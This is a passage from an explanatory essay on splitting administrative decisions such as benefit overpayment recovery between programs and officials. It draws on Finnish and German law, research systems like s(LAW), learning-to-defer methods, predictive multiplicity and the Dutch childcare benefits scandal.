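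Parliament responded by adding a chapter to the Administrative Procedure Act. The amendment, *Laki hallintolain muuttamisesta* (Finlex, 2023), allows a program to conclude a case without a person checking and approving the result only if nothing in the case needs case-by-case consideration, or if an official has already assessed the parts that do.

Deciding whether recovery is "unreasonable in the circumstances" plainly requires such consideration. A Finnish office therefore could not let its program send the demand until an official had considered the claimant's situation. Germany's § 35a would probably allow the program to send it without that step if a legal provision authorised automated recovery.

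The Finnish Government's *Hallituksen esitys eduskunnalle julkisen hallinnon automaattista päätöksentekoa koskevaksi lainsäädännöksi* (2022), the bill behind the legislation on automated decision-making in public administration, gives a tax deduction as an example of a divided decision. A taxpayer claims the deduction and explains why. An official reads the explanation, judges whether the conditions for the deduction are met and enters the answer. The program then combines that answer with the other data and issues the tax decision.

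In the overpayment case, the program would compute the €2,400 and write to the claimant to ask for her account. An official would read her reply and the file, decide whether recovery would be unreasonable, and enter the conclusion. The program would then apply its remaining rules, such as those on time limits, and issue the waiver or the demand. This reverses the usual order in decision support, where the official sees the program's recommendation before forming a view.

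According to the bill, if the official does all of the legal reasoning and the program only carries out the result, the decision is the official's and the new chapter does not apply. The overpayment clause comes close to this, because the finding on reasonableness settles almost everything. The Finnish Government explains that a purely formal approval, such as clicking "approve" without assessing the substance, does not turn an automated decision into a human one, so the chapter still applies.

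The program must follow what Finnish law calls processing rules. Finlex's *Laki julkisen hallinnon tiedonhallinnasta annetun lain muuttamisesta* (2023), which amends the Act on information management in public administration, defines these as rules that a natural person has written in advance. According to the bill, this definition excludes techniques that rely on probability, which would include trained predictive models and language models. During the consultation, some respondents welcomed the exclusion and others wanted the law to be neutral about technology.

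The exclusion applies only to the decision that concludes a case, because the chapter governs nothing else. A language model could still summarise the claimant's letter for the official or draft a decision for them to check. Language models have improved a great deal since 2022, which strengthens the argument for neutrality. But hand-written rules still have the advantage that the office can show afterwards which rule produced a result. The Act requires authorities to be able to do this for at least five years, and to show at which stages a person took part.

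Before an authority starts using an automated procedure, it must document the processing rules clearly enough to demonstrate that they are lawful. The documents must explain how the procedure avoids discrimination, investigates cases, hears the people affected and gives reasons. Each document names the person who approved it, who is responsible for checking that it complies with the law. The authority then makes a *deployment decision*, which sets out the legal basis, lists the supporting documents and names the decision-maker, and publishes it on its website. Each automated decision must state that a program decided the case and where to find the deployment decision.

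By following these duties, the invented benefits office would have caught several of its mistakes, which it missed because nobody compared the specification with the statute. But the €1,000 threshold might still not have been public. The authority must publish the deployment decision and the main information about its use of automation, but the detailed rules may be in a document that the decision only lists. To see them, a claimant might have to suspect that the document matters and ask for it.

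People must also be able to request a free review of an automated decision, unless the decision grants what they asked for. A program may not decide the review, although Finnish Customs has begun to automate some reviews under a special provision.

Finnish authorities use automated decisions routinely. PRH, the patent and registration office, has published deployment decisions for its procedures, and does not count a decision as automated if an officer checks and finalises a draft that the system prepared. Traficom, the transport and communications agency, automates only duties that need no case-by-case consideration, and an official takes over if a case turns out to need it. The Legal Register Centre's (Oikeusrekisterikeskus) *Automated decision-making* also lists tasks in which a person has already assessed the matters that need judgment. YTJ's *Automated decision-making* reports that the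 tax administration partly or completely automates decisions. These agencies mostly describe automating cases that need no judgment, so there is much less evidence about how divided decisions work in practice.

### s(LAW) and Madrid's school places

Finnish law requires an official to assess the open question but does not specify how a program should represent it. The simplest design is an empty field that the official fills in. *Automated Legal Reasoning with Discretion to Act using s(LAW)* (Arias, Moreno-Rebato et al., 2023) describes a more informative program built by Spanish computer scientists and lawyers. It works out whatever the rules settle and returns the remaining lawful options, with reasons, to the body that has to choose.

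They argue that discretion is usually a small part of a procedure otherwise governed by rules. In their hypothetical, an authority awards places in homes for the elderly. Applicants' income, health and social needs determine 90% of the points, and a team of professionals awards the other 10%. A program could compute the 90%, but the team's 10% can still decide the outcome near the cut-off. If one applicant has 71 computed points and another has 68, the team's points determine who gets the last place.

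Arias and colleagues tested s(LAW) on the rules for admission to publicly funded secondary schools in Madrid, which apply when a school has more applicants than places. The rules favour children who have siblings at the school or live nearby, for example, and let each school give some points for "other circumstances". In the coded version, a student needs one common requirement, such as belonging to a large family, and one specific requirement, such as having a sibling at the school. Students who move from a non-bilingual school to a bilingual section must also prove their English. The central rule is short:

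```
obtain_place(St) :-
    met_requirement(St),
    not exception(St).
```

`St` stands for a student, `:-` means "if", the comma means "and", and `not` means there is no evidence for what follows. A student may therefore get a place if they meet the requirements and there is no evidence of an exception. The rule simplifies the real procedure, which ranks applicants by points. The researchers leave the points tables for later work.

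s(LAW) uses a technique called answer set programming. Many older legal programs settle on a single answer, whereas this technique can return every consistent set of conclusions that the rules and facts allow. If the rules leave a question open, the program tries it both ways.

One sample student belongs to a large family and has the English certificate, but has no sibling at the school and lives outside its district. Authorities may move students between districts in a case of *force majeure*, meaning abnormal and unforeseeable events such as a storm that closes a school, and nobody can list these events in advance. For this student, the program gives an explanation along these lines:

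> Student 3 may obtain a place, because
> - the student's family counts as large;
> - the school counts as close, on the assumption that there is force majeure;
> - no exception applies, since the student has the B1 English certificate.

If the user tells the program not to assume force majeure, it finds no way for the student to get a place. An official can see that the result depends on assuming force majeure.

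The program treats missing information in the same way. For another student, it has no information about the family's benefits or the English certificate. The student gets a place if both are in order, but not if the family does not receive the benefit. By comparing the answers, a user can find out which missing fact would change the result. This would be an improvement for the overpaid claimant. Her office's program had no question about whether she had reported the mistake, but a program like s(LAW) could mark the answer as unknown and show the official that it matters. Someone would still have to think of each question in advance, and nobody would have written one about nursing a sister.

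s(LAW) represents discretion by letting a school propose its own criterion. The program checks that the criterion serves the purpose of the rules and does not break the law, then generates one answer in which the school applies it and another in which it doesn't. A criterion that favours foreign students passes because it promotes diversity. One that favours a particular ethnic group also promotes diversity but fails because it discriminates by race, and the program outputs that reason.

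The researchers entered as facts the legal conclusions that favouring foreign students promotes diversity and that favouring an ethnic group is racial discrimination, so the program did not derive either one. They listed sex, race and religion as forbidden grounds but not nationality, so the program can't flag that the first criterion disadvantages Spanish students. Here too, coding the rules meant interpreting the law, even though the system was designed to leave the choice to a person.

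A subtler problem concerns weak discretion. Arias and colleagues define discretion as a choice between options that are equally valid in law, so a court may not ask why the school preferred one of them. They treat force majeure differently, as a vague concept that a court can check an authority has applied correctly. "Unreasonable" resembles force majeure in this respect. In the same notation, the overpayment clause might look like this:

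```
recover(C) :- overpaid(C), not unreasonable(C).
unreasonable(C) :- not reasonable(C).
reasonable(C) :- not unreasonable(C).
```

The program would return two answers for the claimant, recovery if it is reasonable and no recovery if it is unreasonable. Both are consistent with the code, but in her case one of them is probably unlawful. An official who saw them side by side might think either could be chosen freely. The screen would need to show that the law requires a decision on reasonableness, and that a tribunal may correct that decision.

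s(LAW) is a research prototype, which its developers ran on a laptop with six sample students. They present it as support for the competent body, and note that most Spanish scholars reject full automation of discretionary decisions.

### Grading what a judge may do

A program that returns two lawful options does not show how strong the case is for each. Deontic logic, the formal study of obligation and permission, has the same limitation in its standard form. It can express that a judge may give custody of a child to either parent, but not that the circumstances favour one of them. Dik and Markovich, in *Modeling Judicial Discretion with Nuanced Permissions* (2024), try to address this by grading the permissions.

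One example is Hungarian custody law, which tells judges to decide in the child's best interest. A Supreme Court directive, which no longer formally applies but which judges still tend to follow, requires them to consider all the circumstances together. Judges therefore have weak discretion in Dworkin's sense, since they may treat some circumstances as especially important in a particular case but may not give one excessive weight and ignore the rest.

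Dik and Markovich call a permission *rather-so* if a circumstance counts in favour of choosing a parent, *better-not* if it counts against, and *neutral* if the judge should not count it either way. The formula for a rather-so permission is

P⁺(*p*) = P(*p*) ∧ Pref(*p*)

In plain words, the judge may choose a home with feature *p*, and all else being equal, having that feature is better than lacking it. For example, a parent's support for the child's contact with the other parent counts in favour of that parent's home. A parent's ethnicity is neutral, because human rights law forbids the judge to weigh it. In some circumstances, such as when a parent is in prison, the judge may not choose that parent's home.

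Each feature also has a weight from 1 to 100. The judge adds the weights in a parent's favour, subtracts those against, and compares the totals. In one real case, simplified for the paper, both parents were suitable, but the father could not have coped with two children alone, so choosing him would have meant separating them. The younger child was three, and the judge thought a child of that age primarily needed its mother. Dik and Markovich give 100 points to suitability, 10 to the mother's care and 10 to the separation. For the younger child, the mother scores 100 + 10 = 110 and the father 100 − 10 = 90.

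In another case, one parent had taken the child abroad without the other's consent. The other parent had once hit the child, and the child wanted to stay with the parent who had moved. The first judge thought that parent had turned the child against the other, so the child's wish counted for neither side. That left only the move, and the other parent won. The appeal court found that the child was old enough to have a reliable opinion and that the first judge had given the move too much weight. Dik and Markovich represent the appeal court's decision by giving the parent who moved 100 points for the child's wish and subtracting 60 for the move, which leaves that parent ahead by 40 to 0.

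The model is useful for showing where the two courts disagreed, but its numerical weights barely affect the result in either case. In the first case, the mother wins whatever positive weights the judge chooses, because every difference between the parents favours her. In the appeal, the researchers assume that a child's reliable wish outranks everything else, so the parent the child prefers cannot score lower. Both results therefore depend almost entirely on how the judges graded the circumstances. A case with strong considerations on both sides and no fixed ranking would be a better test, because the judge would have to justify the weights.

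Dik and Markovich accept that the final comparison takes place outside their logic, and say they are not proposing to automate such decisions. They chose custody, where automation seems least desirable, to show that even this kind of judgment has a structure. Their contribution is a formal logic, not a working system. A benefits office could still borrow the grading for its records. The official might mark the claimant's two calls as favouring waiver, the loss of public money as counting against it, and her rudeness on the phone as neutral. If a tribunal disagreed, it could identify the circumstance the official had marked wrongly.

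### Three axes for legal tasks

Before an office divides a decision, it needs a way to tell which parts suit a program. *Modeling the Evolution of Legal Discretion* (Kannai, Schild and Zeleznikow, 2007) proposed three axes for classifying legal tasks, and *The benefits and dangers of using machine learning* (Zeleznikow, 2023) explained them with examples.

A task is *bounded* if people know in advance every issue that could matter. It is *well-defined* if they can measure each issue and know how the issues combine. The last axis runs from *binary* tasks, with two possible outcomes, to *continuous* ones, with many.

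Zeleznikow's example of a well-defined task is the Australian age pension, which depends on reaching 67 and having an income below a set limit. English sentencing in the 1980s and 1990s was bounded but not well-defined, because guidelines listed the relevant issues but not how to combine them. Arias and colleagues, summarizing the scheme, classify a refugee claim as unbounded, undefined and binary.

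Zeleznikow recommends hand-written rules for bounded, well-defined tasks. Machine learning can suit bounded tasks that are not well-defined, if there are plenty of ordinary past cases. He and his colleagues built one such system, Split-Up, to predict how Australian judges would divide a couple's property after divorce. But legal data can quickly run short. Of the 400 cases available to them, only 103 were solely about property.

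The overpayment case contains two tasks that belong in different categories. Computing the €2,400 is bounded and well-defined, and the result can be any amount. Deciding whether recovery would be unreasonable is unbounded, because "in the circumstances" allows facts that nobody has listed. It is also undefined, because no formula weighs the claimant's honesty against the cost to the public, and binary, because the clause allows only recovery or waiver. It therefore belongs with the refugee claim, although far less depends on it. Since a single sentence in a statute can contain both kinds of task, an office should classify each part separately.

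An office can also change where a task falls. If it gave officials a closed list of factors, the question of reasonableness would become bounded and much easier to program, but the official could no longer consider the sister unless the list included illness in the family. The boundary can also be unclear. Arias and colleagues call admissions to Madrid's schools bounded, but schools may add "other circumstances", so the task is bounded only once each school has chosen its criteria. Kannai and colleagues do not claim that their scheme is complete or exact.

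If the office put the computed and judged parts in the Finnish order, it could divide the case like this:

| Step | Who does it | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Compute the overpayment | Program | The statute supplies a formula |
| Ask the claimant what happened | Program sends the letter, with space for a free answer | Nobody can list every relevant fact |
| Establish who caused the error | Program proposes an answer from the records, official confirms it | The records may be incomplete |
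| Decide whether recovery would be unreasonable | Official | The statute calls for case-by-case judgment |
| Issue the waiver or the demand | Program, using the official's conclusion and reasons | Fixed rules cover the form, deadline and appeal notice |

The program must not move from the letter to the demand until an official has recorded a conclusion, even if the claimant doesn't reply.

### Where the division can fail

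Deciding which parts of a decision need judgment is itself a judgment about the law. The Finnish bill would have let an authority automate a case if the authority had assessed beforehand that nothing in it needed individual consideration. Parliament removed the reference to the authority's prior assessment, so the test now depends on whether anything in the case actually needs individual consideration. This should make it easier for a court to disagree with the authority, but the authority still makes the first decision about what needs individual consideration when it writes the processing rules.

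The bill advises authorities to look for "type cases", which share their essential features and would always be decided the same way by the authority. Under the bill, these can exist even where legislation is vague, as with the law on motor insurance, if practice is settled. The bill also lets authorities use thresholds, for instance by treating income above a certain figure as always meeting a condition.

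The €1,000 threshold could return this way if the office concluded from its past files that recovery is never unreasonable when a claimant has more than €1,000 in savings. That conclusion would be wrong, because the files would not show circumstances like the overpaid claimant's. The bill requires an authority to be satisfied that the rule's result is clearly lawful, but an office that has never recorded unusual facts may be satisfied too easily.

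A safer design would use a threshold only to grant waivers, as the statute that waives small debts by rule does, and would send everyone else to an official. If the rule is slightly too generous, the public loses some money, but nobody has to repay a debt without individual consideration.

The official's part may also become a formality. An official who has to assess 300 files in a seven-and-a-half-hour day has 90 seconds for each. In that time she can find the amount and the savings, but she probably can't read a two-page letter and think about it. The record that Finland requires of where a person took part would show that she entered an answer, but not whether she had read the letter. The bill's warning about formal approval concerns the end of the process, but an assessment at the start can equally be made without real consideration.

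If the official's screen offers only "reasonable" and "unreasonable", the program has to supply the explanation, and everyone who must repay will receive the same paragraph. The office could instead require the official to write a sentence about the circumstance that mattered most, and include it in the letter. She could paste in a stock sentence, but a reviewer who read 50 of her decisions would notice. Writing takes time, so this requirement would reduce the savings that made automation attractive.

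Facts and values may not separate cleanly either. If the office made the first mistaken payment and kept paying after the claimant had telephoned twice, the "cause of the error" for the later months depends partly on what each side should have done, even though it looks like a fact that a program can read from a field. In the Hungarian appeal, the court had to decide whether the child's wish was reliable before giving it any weight, and that finding required more than simple measurement. An official who receives such answers as settled facts no longer makes the whole judgment.

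The part of a decision that looks routine may be the part that is wrong. Zeleznikow quotes a submission to the Robodebt Royal Commission from the Australian Society for Computers and Law and a research centre at the University of New South Wales. It recommends automating "the easy, routine parts of the decision" so that people can deal with the discretionary ones. This is sensible as a general aim, but dividing an annual income by 26 also looked routine. The official therefore needs the power to reopen the program's calculation as well as to decide the question left to her. Without that power, an Australian officer with full discretion to waive unreasonable debts would have been deciding whether to recover money that nobody owed.

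## Sending individual cases to a person

Requiring an official to review every overpayment would protect claimants, but it would be expensive. If the office overpays 10,000 people a year and each review costs €30 in staff time, the reviews would cost €300,000 a year, mostly for files where the answer is obvious. The office could instead use *referral*, where the program decides the obvious cases and passes the others to a person before any decision goes out. Finland's general legislation would not allow this for the overpayment clause, because the clause requires individual consideration of every case, but some other countries' laws are less strict.

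The results then depend heavily on how the office picks the cases. It can refer files with a predefined feature, such as a death in the household. It can refer files on which a trained model has low confidence, or on which several equally accurate models disagree. It can also pick files at random or let claimants ask for a person.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let *p* be the chance that a competent official would decide a case differently from the program, *c* the harm of a wrong automatic result, and *r* the cost of a review. Without a review, the expected harm is *p* × *c*. The office should therefore refer the case when

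*p* × *c* > *r*

If a wrong decision costs €2,400 (*c*) and a review costs €30 (*r*), a case is referred when its probability of error (*p*) is above 30 / 2,400 = 1.25%. For 1,000 files at that threshold, reviews would cost €30,000 and correct about 12.5 decisions, saving the same amount. For a debt of €200, the same review would pay for itself only above 15%.

The threshold for the larger debt is very low. Even if a program agreed with officials in 98% of such cases, the office should refer all of them to a person if it could not tell which cases were the other 2%.

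Both *c* and *p* are harder to determine than they appear in the arithmetic. A wrongful recovery moves €2,400 from the claimant to the office, so society has not lost that sum. But a claimant who, to repay the money, borrows at high interest or misses her rent may suffer more than €2,400 of harm. An office that counted only its own money would count no harm from a wrongful recovery, and would refer only the cases in which the program might wrongly waive a debt.

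Disagreement among competent officials raises *p*. If one in ten would waive a debt that the other nine would recover, *p* is at least 10% whatever the program decides. The rule then refers the case, even though a review would mostly reproduce the disagreement. When estimating *p*, the office should count only the differences that a review would correct, such as those caused by a fact the program missed.

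### Low confidence and learning to defer

A trained model already supplies an estimate of *p*. If it gives a 97% chance that officials would recover a €2,400 debt, the expected harm of recovering it automatically is 3% of €2,400, or €72, and the office refers the file to a person. This works only if the model is well calibrated.

A cut-off on confidence also doesn't account for how accurate the official would be. Suppose that in cases about disputed household arrangements, the model and the officials are each wrong 20% of the time, while in cases about self-employed claimants, the model is wrong 8% of the time and the officials 1%. A confidence cut-off would refer the household cases first, because the model is less confident about them. But referring a household case costs €30 and doesn't reduce the expected error rate, whereas referring a self-employed case avoids €168 of expected harm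 for the same €30, a net gain of €138.

*Learning to defer* is a family of methods that train the referral choice together with the model. Each training example contains the recorded facts, the correct answer and what a human expert decided. If the model answers, it incurs a cost of *c* whenever it is wrong. If it defers, it incurs *r*, plus *c* whenever the expert is wrong. Training looks for the combination of answers and referrals with the lowest total cost, so the model should defer when

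*c* × P(model wrong) > *r* + *c* × P(expert wrong)

Training both parts together also lets the model become more accurate on the files it handles itself, at the expense of accuracy on files that people will handle anyway.

The total cost is hard to minimise directly because it jumps whenever an answer changes from wrong to right, and ordinary training methods need a quantity that changes smoothly. Researchers therefore minimise a smooth formula instead, called a *surrogate loss*, and often treat "defer" as one more possible answer. They call a surrogate consistent if minimising it leads to the best referral rule, given enough data and a flexible enough model. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) credits Mozannar and Sontag with a consistent surrogate for a single expert in 2020. It also lists later methods for several experts and for experts who did not appear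 in training. Other methods learn the referral rule after the model is finished, which would suit an agency that has bought its model.

Recent methods can also choose which person to ask. *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tested one on small photographs that people had sorted into ten categories. The researchers used the human labels to build three simulated experts, each reliable on different categories. The experts that the learned method consulted were substantially more accurate than those consulted by a comparison method, which used the model's answer when its confidence was at least 0.5 and otherwise picked an expert at random. A benefits office might similarly learn to send self-employed claimants to the official who understands business accounts.

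Unlike sorting photographs, however, deciding what is "unreasonable" has no correct answers to check against, only the decisions of officials and tribunals. If the office trains a model on its officials' decisions, the officials are right by definition, so P(expert wrong) is zero and the formula becomes *p* × *c* > *r* again. Tribunal decisions would be a more independent test, but they exist only for people who appealed.

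Officials' behaviour and availability can also change. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) assumes that the cases in use resemble one fixed distribution, and acknowledges that such changes in experts would need a different model. It also warns that error rates may differ between groups and that accountability may be unclear when a model and a person share a decision. Two later papers address experts who change over time (*Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, 2026) and experts who are overloaded (*To Defer or Not to Defer? Online Learning with LLMs and Congested Experts*, 2026).

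Congestion raises a legal difficulty as well as a technical one. When every extra file delays all the files behind it, the true cost of a review might rise from €30 to €120, and the threshold for sending a case to review from 1.25% to 5%. A claimant at 3% would then see an official in a quiet month but not in a busy one. That may be efficient, but it would be hard to justify to her, since neither her circumstances nor the statute has changed.

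### Disagreement among equally accurate models

Developers can usually train many models that are about equally accurate overall but wrong about different people. Researchers call this *predictive multiplicity*. Whether a particular claimant has to pay may then depend on which model the office happened to buy.

In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) propose measuring how much the models disagree about each person. Their *conflict ratio* is the share of models on the minority side. If 120 of 200 models predict recovery and 80 predict waiver, the ratio is 80 / 200 = 0.4. It runs from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly. An office could refer every case with a ratio above, say, 0.2 to a person.

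This works only if the models differ enough. Frohnapfel and colleagues created artificial data in which half of the cases were decided by coin toss. They first trained 10,000 models on the same data, and these models disagreed far less than they should have. When the researchers instead trained each model on its own random resample of the data, a set of just 200 models came close to the true amount of conflict.

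The analysis included any model whose accuracy was within ten percentage points of the best model's, which was about 78%. That margin seems generous, because a model that is right 68% of the time is not really equal to one that is right 78% of the time. Some of the conflict may just come from the worse models.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to tell the organisations using them, "when appropriate", how the systems perform for specific persons. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that conflict ratios are one way to comply. But the Act also mentions groups of persons, so a provider could argue that group figures are enough. *The National Law Review* reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

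The evidence varies on how much conflict to expect between models. In medicine, *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that groups of models that abstain when too few agree make fewer conflicting predictions and are more accurate. It suggests automating decisions where consensus is high and deferring to experts where it is not. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that the predictions of many equally good models may overlap so much that the problem is far milder than worst-case calculations imply. If so, few cases would need to go to a person.

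An office can also remove the disagreement without involving a person. *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice* (2025) examines an algorithm by Roth and Tolbert that repeatedly corrects two conflicting models until they agree on nearly everyone, without making either less accurate. This is attractive for a forecast, but for a standard such as "unreasonable", the conflict may be a sign that the case is arguable, and an office that reconciled its models would lose that sign.

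### Claimants who look routine

These statistical triggers are all limited because they estimate *p* only from recorded facts. The overpaid claimant's file looks like thousands of others, so the model's prediction has high confidence. The 200 models' predictions for her also agree, because the models were all trained on the same columns.

Suppose an official who heard the full story would waive the debt in ten of 1,000 files that look like hers. Then *p* is 1% for the whole group, the expected harm is €24 a file, and the rule refers none of them. By this calculation the office comes out ahead, because it saves €30,000 in reviews and makes €24,000 in wrongful demands. But those demands all fall on the ten people whom the words "in the circumstances" should have protected. If anyone knew about the telephone calls and the sister, *p* for this claimant might be 90%.

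The office would probably not even estimate the 1% correctly. Past officials worked from the same thin files, so they may have waived only two of those debts. A model trained on their decisions would then estimate *p* at 0.2%.

| Trigger | Would it find the overpaid claimant? | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Listed feature | Only if someone listed a feature that her file shows | Officials read every file with that feature |
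| Low confidence | No | Officials read cases they may find just as hard |
| Model disagreement | No | The office trains and maintains many models |
| Claimant's request | Yes, if she knows she can ask and does so | Claimants' effort, and reviews of weak requests |
| Random sampling | With the same chance as anyone else | Officials investigate many ordinary files |

Listed features can pick out cases for review even when a program lacks the fact that matters. The benefits program has no record of what the claimant said on the telephone, but the telephone system may well have logged her call. The office could refer everyone who called during the months of the overpayment, whatever they said. Staff would have to read many irrelevant files, and someone would still have to think of the connection between calls and overpayments beforehand.

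A request brings in facts that nobody thought of. The office's first letter could mention the reasonableness test, and an official would review the file of any claimant who wrote back. If 2,000 of 10,000 people wrote back, the reviews would cost €60,000, and they would recover that cost if 25 of them changed a decision.

That calculation leaves out the work claimants do. Someone who has just buried her sister has to open the letter, understand that her grief is legally relevant and describe it to strangers. People who are ill, who read badly or who fear the office will find this hardest, and they may have some of the strongest cases. The office can make this easier by asking plain questions, such as "Did you tell us about the mistake?", and by accepting answers by telephone.

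Random sampling catches only a few of the people who never reply. A 2% sample of 10,000 files is 200 files, which cost €6,000 to review in the ordinary way. If 1% of all files are missing a decisive fact, the sample will contain two of them on average, with about a 13% chance of containing none. Sampling is more useful because it can show the office what its records lack. If officials find two claimants who nursed dying relatives, the office can add a question about this to the letter for everyone. This works only if officials contact the people in the sample, because the missing facts aren't in the files.

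### The exception in the German tax code

German tax law uses listed risks, random checks and taxpayers' requests to send cases to an official. Under § 155(4) of the tax code (*Abgabenordnung*), the authorities may assess a tax entirely automatically unless there is reason for an official to handle the individual case. The explanatory notes that the Bundestag printed with the 2016 bill describe what counts as a reason.

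Taxpayers must have a free-text field for anything a program can't process. They can use it to ask for a closer look at a question of fact or law, say that they have departed from the authority's reading of the law, or apply for a discretionary decision that affects their tax. Any of these sends the return to an official. The field also serves as notice that a program may handle everything if the taxpayer leaves it blank. Unlike § 35a, which sorts whole types of decision, this test lets one taxpayer take a return out of automated processing by writing one sentence.

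People have to file a return anyway, so the field adds little work. The overpaid claimant never filed anything, so an office would have to write to her first. Germany's code for social benefits has a similar exception, but Fraenkel-Haeberle and Langer point out that it does not specify how a person should ask for an official's attention.

A risk management system picks out other returns. According to the Bundestag's notes, its main purposes include preventing tax evasion and detecting fraud, and the authorities keep its criteria secret where taxpayers could otherwise tailor their returns to them. An authority may also, according to the notes, weigh the expected work against the likely gain in tax. This is close to the referral rule, with *c* as lost revenue. The law requires officials to consider facts in the taxpayer's favour, but a filter built to find lost revenue is unlikely to pick out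 someone who has paid too much.

Officials still handle most returns. Programs completed 16.7% of income tax assessments in 2024, up from 12.9% in 2022, according to the Bundestag's *Entwicklungen beim Steuervollzug 2024* (2025), a government answer to a parliamentary question.

The code also requires the system to select enough cases at random for officials to examine thoroughly. In the state of Rhineland-Palatinate, which makes over 1.3 million income tax assessments a year, the tax administration cut the share of cases selected at random from 3% to 2%. Rechnungshof Rheinland-Pfalz's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuerveranlagung* (2020), an audit covering 488 randomly selected assessments, reports defects in 293 of them (60%). Officials had investigated the facts in only one case in five, and often skipped simple checks, such as the distance from home to work. They had examined the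 random cases no more thoroughly than cases in which they only had to clear individual warnings.

The errors cost the state more than €184,000 in total through assessments that were too low, and cost taxpayers less than €9,000 through assessments that were too high. The tax administration replied that most of the cases predated its training on random selection. But three years later, Bavaria's auditors still wanted a marked improvement in their own state. ORH's *Risikomanagement bei der Einkommensteuer* (2023) reports that the Bavarian finance ministry decided against special quality teams because it knew of no evidence from other states that they helped. The auditors answered that only one state had such teams, so there could hardly be any such evidence.

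This result is discouraging for weak discretion. These officials had a statutory duty to look closely, and the facts at issue were mostly simpler than those in the case of the dying sister. Officials reviewing a sample of overpayment cases would need a written instruction to contact the claimant, and someone would need to check that they had done so.

### Hardship clauses and the Dutch benefits scandal

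A legislature can write a rule for ordinary cases and add a hardship clause, which allows an exception where the result would be seriously unfair. The German tax reform did something similar with surcharges for late returns. To reduce disputes over discretionary decisions, the Bundestag's bill made the surcharge compulsory in many cases and dropped the taxpayer's ability to pay as a criterion. An authority can still waive the surcharge as unfair, but under a different section of the law. A taxpayer who appeals against the surcharge can dispute only whether the conditions were met, whether the authority had extended the deadline and how it calculated the amount. A taxpayer who wants to argue unfairness has to know to apply separately.

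The Dutch childcare allowance shows what can happen without a working exception. The tax administration pays part of the cost of childcare, and parents pay the rest. For years, if parents could not show that they had paid their full share, the administration reclaimed the whole year's allowance. A parent who had received €10,000 and was €500 short could have to repay all €10,000. The administration read the law as requiring this, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed until October 2019. A parliamentary committee published its report, *Ongekend onrecht* ("unprecedented injustice"), in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

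By then, Parliament's 2020 amendment to the law on these allowances had added a hardship clause and let the administration reduce demands that would have disproportionate effects.

The scandal also shows that referring a case to a person protects someone only if that person has the power to decide it differently. From 2013 the administration used a trained model to score applications for risk, and officials reviewed the ones with the highest scores. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that these officials were not told why a score was high. For the parents, this review meant suspicion and delay. While the all-or-nothing reading lasted, even an official who fully understood a family's situation could not reduce the debt in proportion to the missing payment.

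A hardship clause provides that power, but it does not ensure that a person sees the file. The invented overpayment statute has always included the exception "unless recovery would be unreasonable", and the program still sent the demand. The threshold for the exception also matters. A claimant who could just about repay €2,400 in instalments might fail a test of serious unfairness but pass a test of unreasonableness, so a legislature that replaced the unreasonableness test with the serious unfairness test would narrow her protection.

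### Automating only favourable decisions

An office can avoid estimating *p* for adverse decisions by having the program only approve cases and leaving all refusals to an official. Finnish Customs mostly works this way. It made about 13.7 million decisions in 2024 and automated about 98% of them. The program normally decides a case only when it accepts the customer's declaration or application. Otherwise, Customs hears the customer and an official decides. Customs also selects some cases suitable for automation for manual handling, by risk and at random, and never automates sanctions.

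There are two exceptions. A program may refuse a request to cancel an import declaration before clearance, and it may cancel a declaration when the customer has let a time limit expire. The customer can then submit a new declaration, so the harm is usually small.

Customs applies the same principle when a customer asks it to review a decision. Since January 2024 a program has been able to grant a review based on a new claim or new evidence, but an official must issue any refusal. Traficom, the transport agency, leaves all reviews to officials.

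At Customs, a customer's silence can also lead to an automatic decision. For some corrections that need individual judgment, an official assesses the case and Customs sends the customer a proposal. If the customer accepts it or does not reply in time, the program confirms it. This is more defensible than the process in the invented benefits office because a person has already judged the case.

In the overpayment case, a program of this kind could waive debts but never demand payment. An official would review the case of the claimant with €1,150 even if it did not look unusual, the claimant did not ask for help and it was not picked in a sample. If the program waived 4,000 of 10,000 debts, officials would review the other 6,000 at a cost of €180,000. This would save much less than Customs saves, because most customs declarations are acceptable, while most overpayments probably do not qualify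 for an automatic waiver.

It may seem unfair that some people get an answer in seconds while others wait for weeks. The Bundestag's notes set a target of at most ten days for fully automated tax returns, at a time when returns took more than 40 days on average. People with irregular work, foreign documents or complicated families are less likely to meet the program's conditions for approval, so they may be overrepresented among those who wait.

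The difference in speed does not in itself wrong anyone. If the program takes over the easy files and the office keeps its staff, people in the slow queue should get an answer sooner than before. The danger is that the office will cut staff to save money. Suppose 200 difficult files arrive each week and an official can handle 40. Five officials can keep up, but with four the backlog grows by 40 files a week, and after six months a new claimant waits more than six weeks for anyone to open her file. Whoever authorizes the program should therefore also commit to a maximum wait for people whose files go to an official.

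The harm caused by waiting for an official depends on the decision. A claimant who was overpaid loses little if the office collects nothing until an official has decided, although the wait is still worrying. An applicant for a basic benefit has no income while she waits, so making her wait two months when her neighbour was approved automatically is a serious inequality. A provisional payment would reduce that inequality but could create new overpayments.

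Wrongly favourable decisions also harm the public. A program that can only approve applications will attract people who learn what to enter, which is a good reason to keep checking a sample of approvals. Some decisions also favour one person only by disadvantaging another. Customs does not automate decisions that concern other parties. In school admissions, as in Madrid, giving a place to one student may take it from another, so an office there could not assume that automatic approval is harmless.

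## Keeping an official's judgment independent of a recommendation

If a program is allowed to waive debts but not to demand payment, an official has to decide the remaining 6,000 cases, and each file will probably reach her with the program's recommendation attached. Suppose the overpaid claimant's file shows "Recover €2,400, confidence 97%". The official has full legal power to waive the debt, but if she only glances at that line and clicks "confirm", nobody has weighed the two telephone calls or the sister's illness.

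### Why an official may stop weighing

Researchers studied automation bias in aircraft cockpits long before most governments bought risk scores. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error. People make errors of omission when they miss a problem because the program did not flag it, and errors of commission when they follow a wrong recommendation despite having information that contradicts it. An official makes an error of commission by confirming the demand even though the file contains a clerk's note of the telephone calls.

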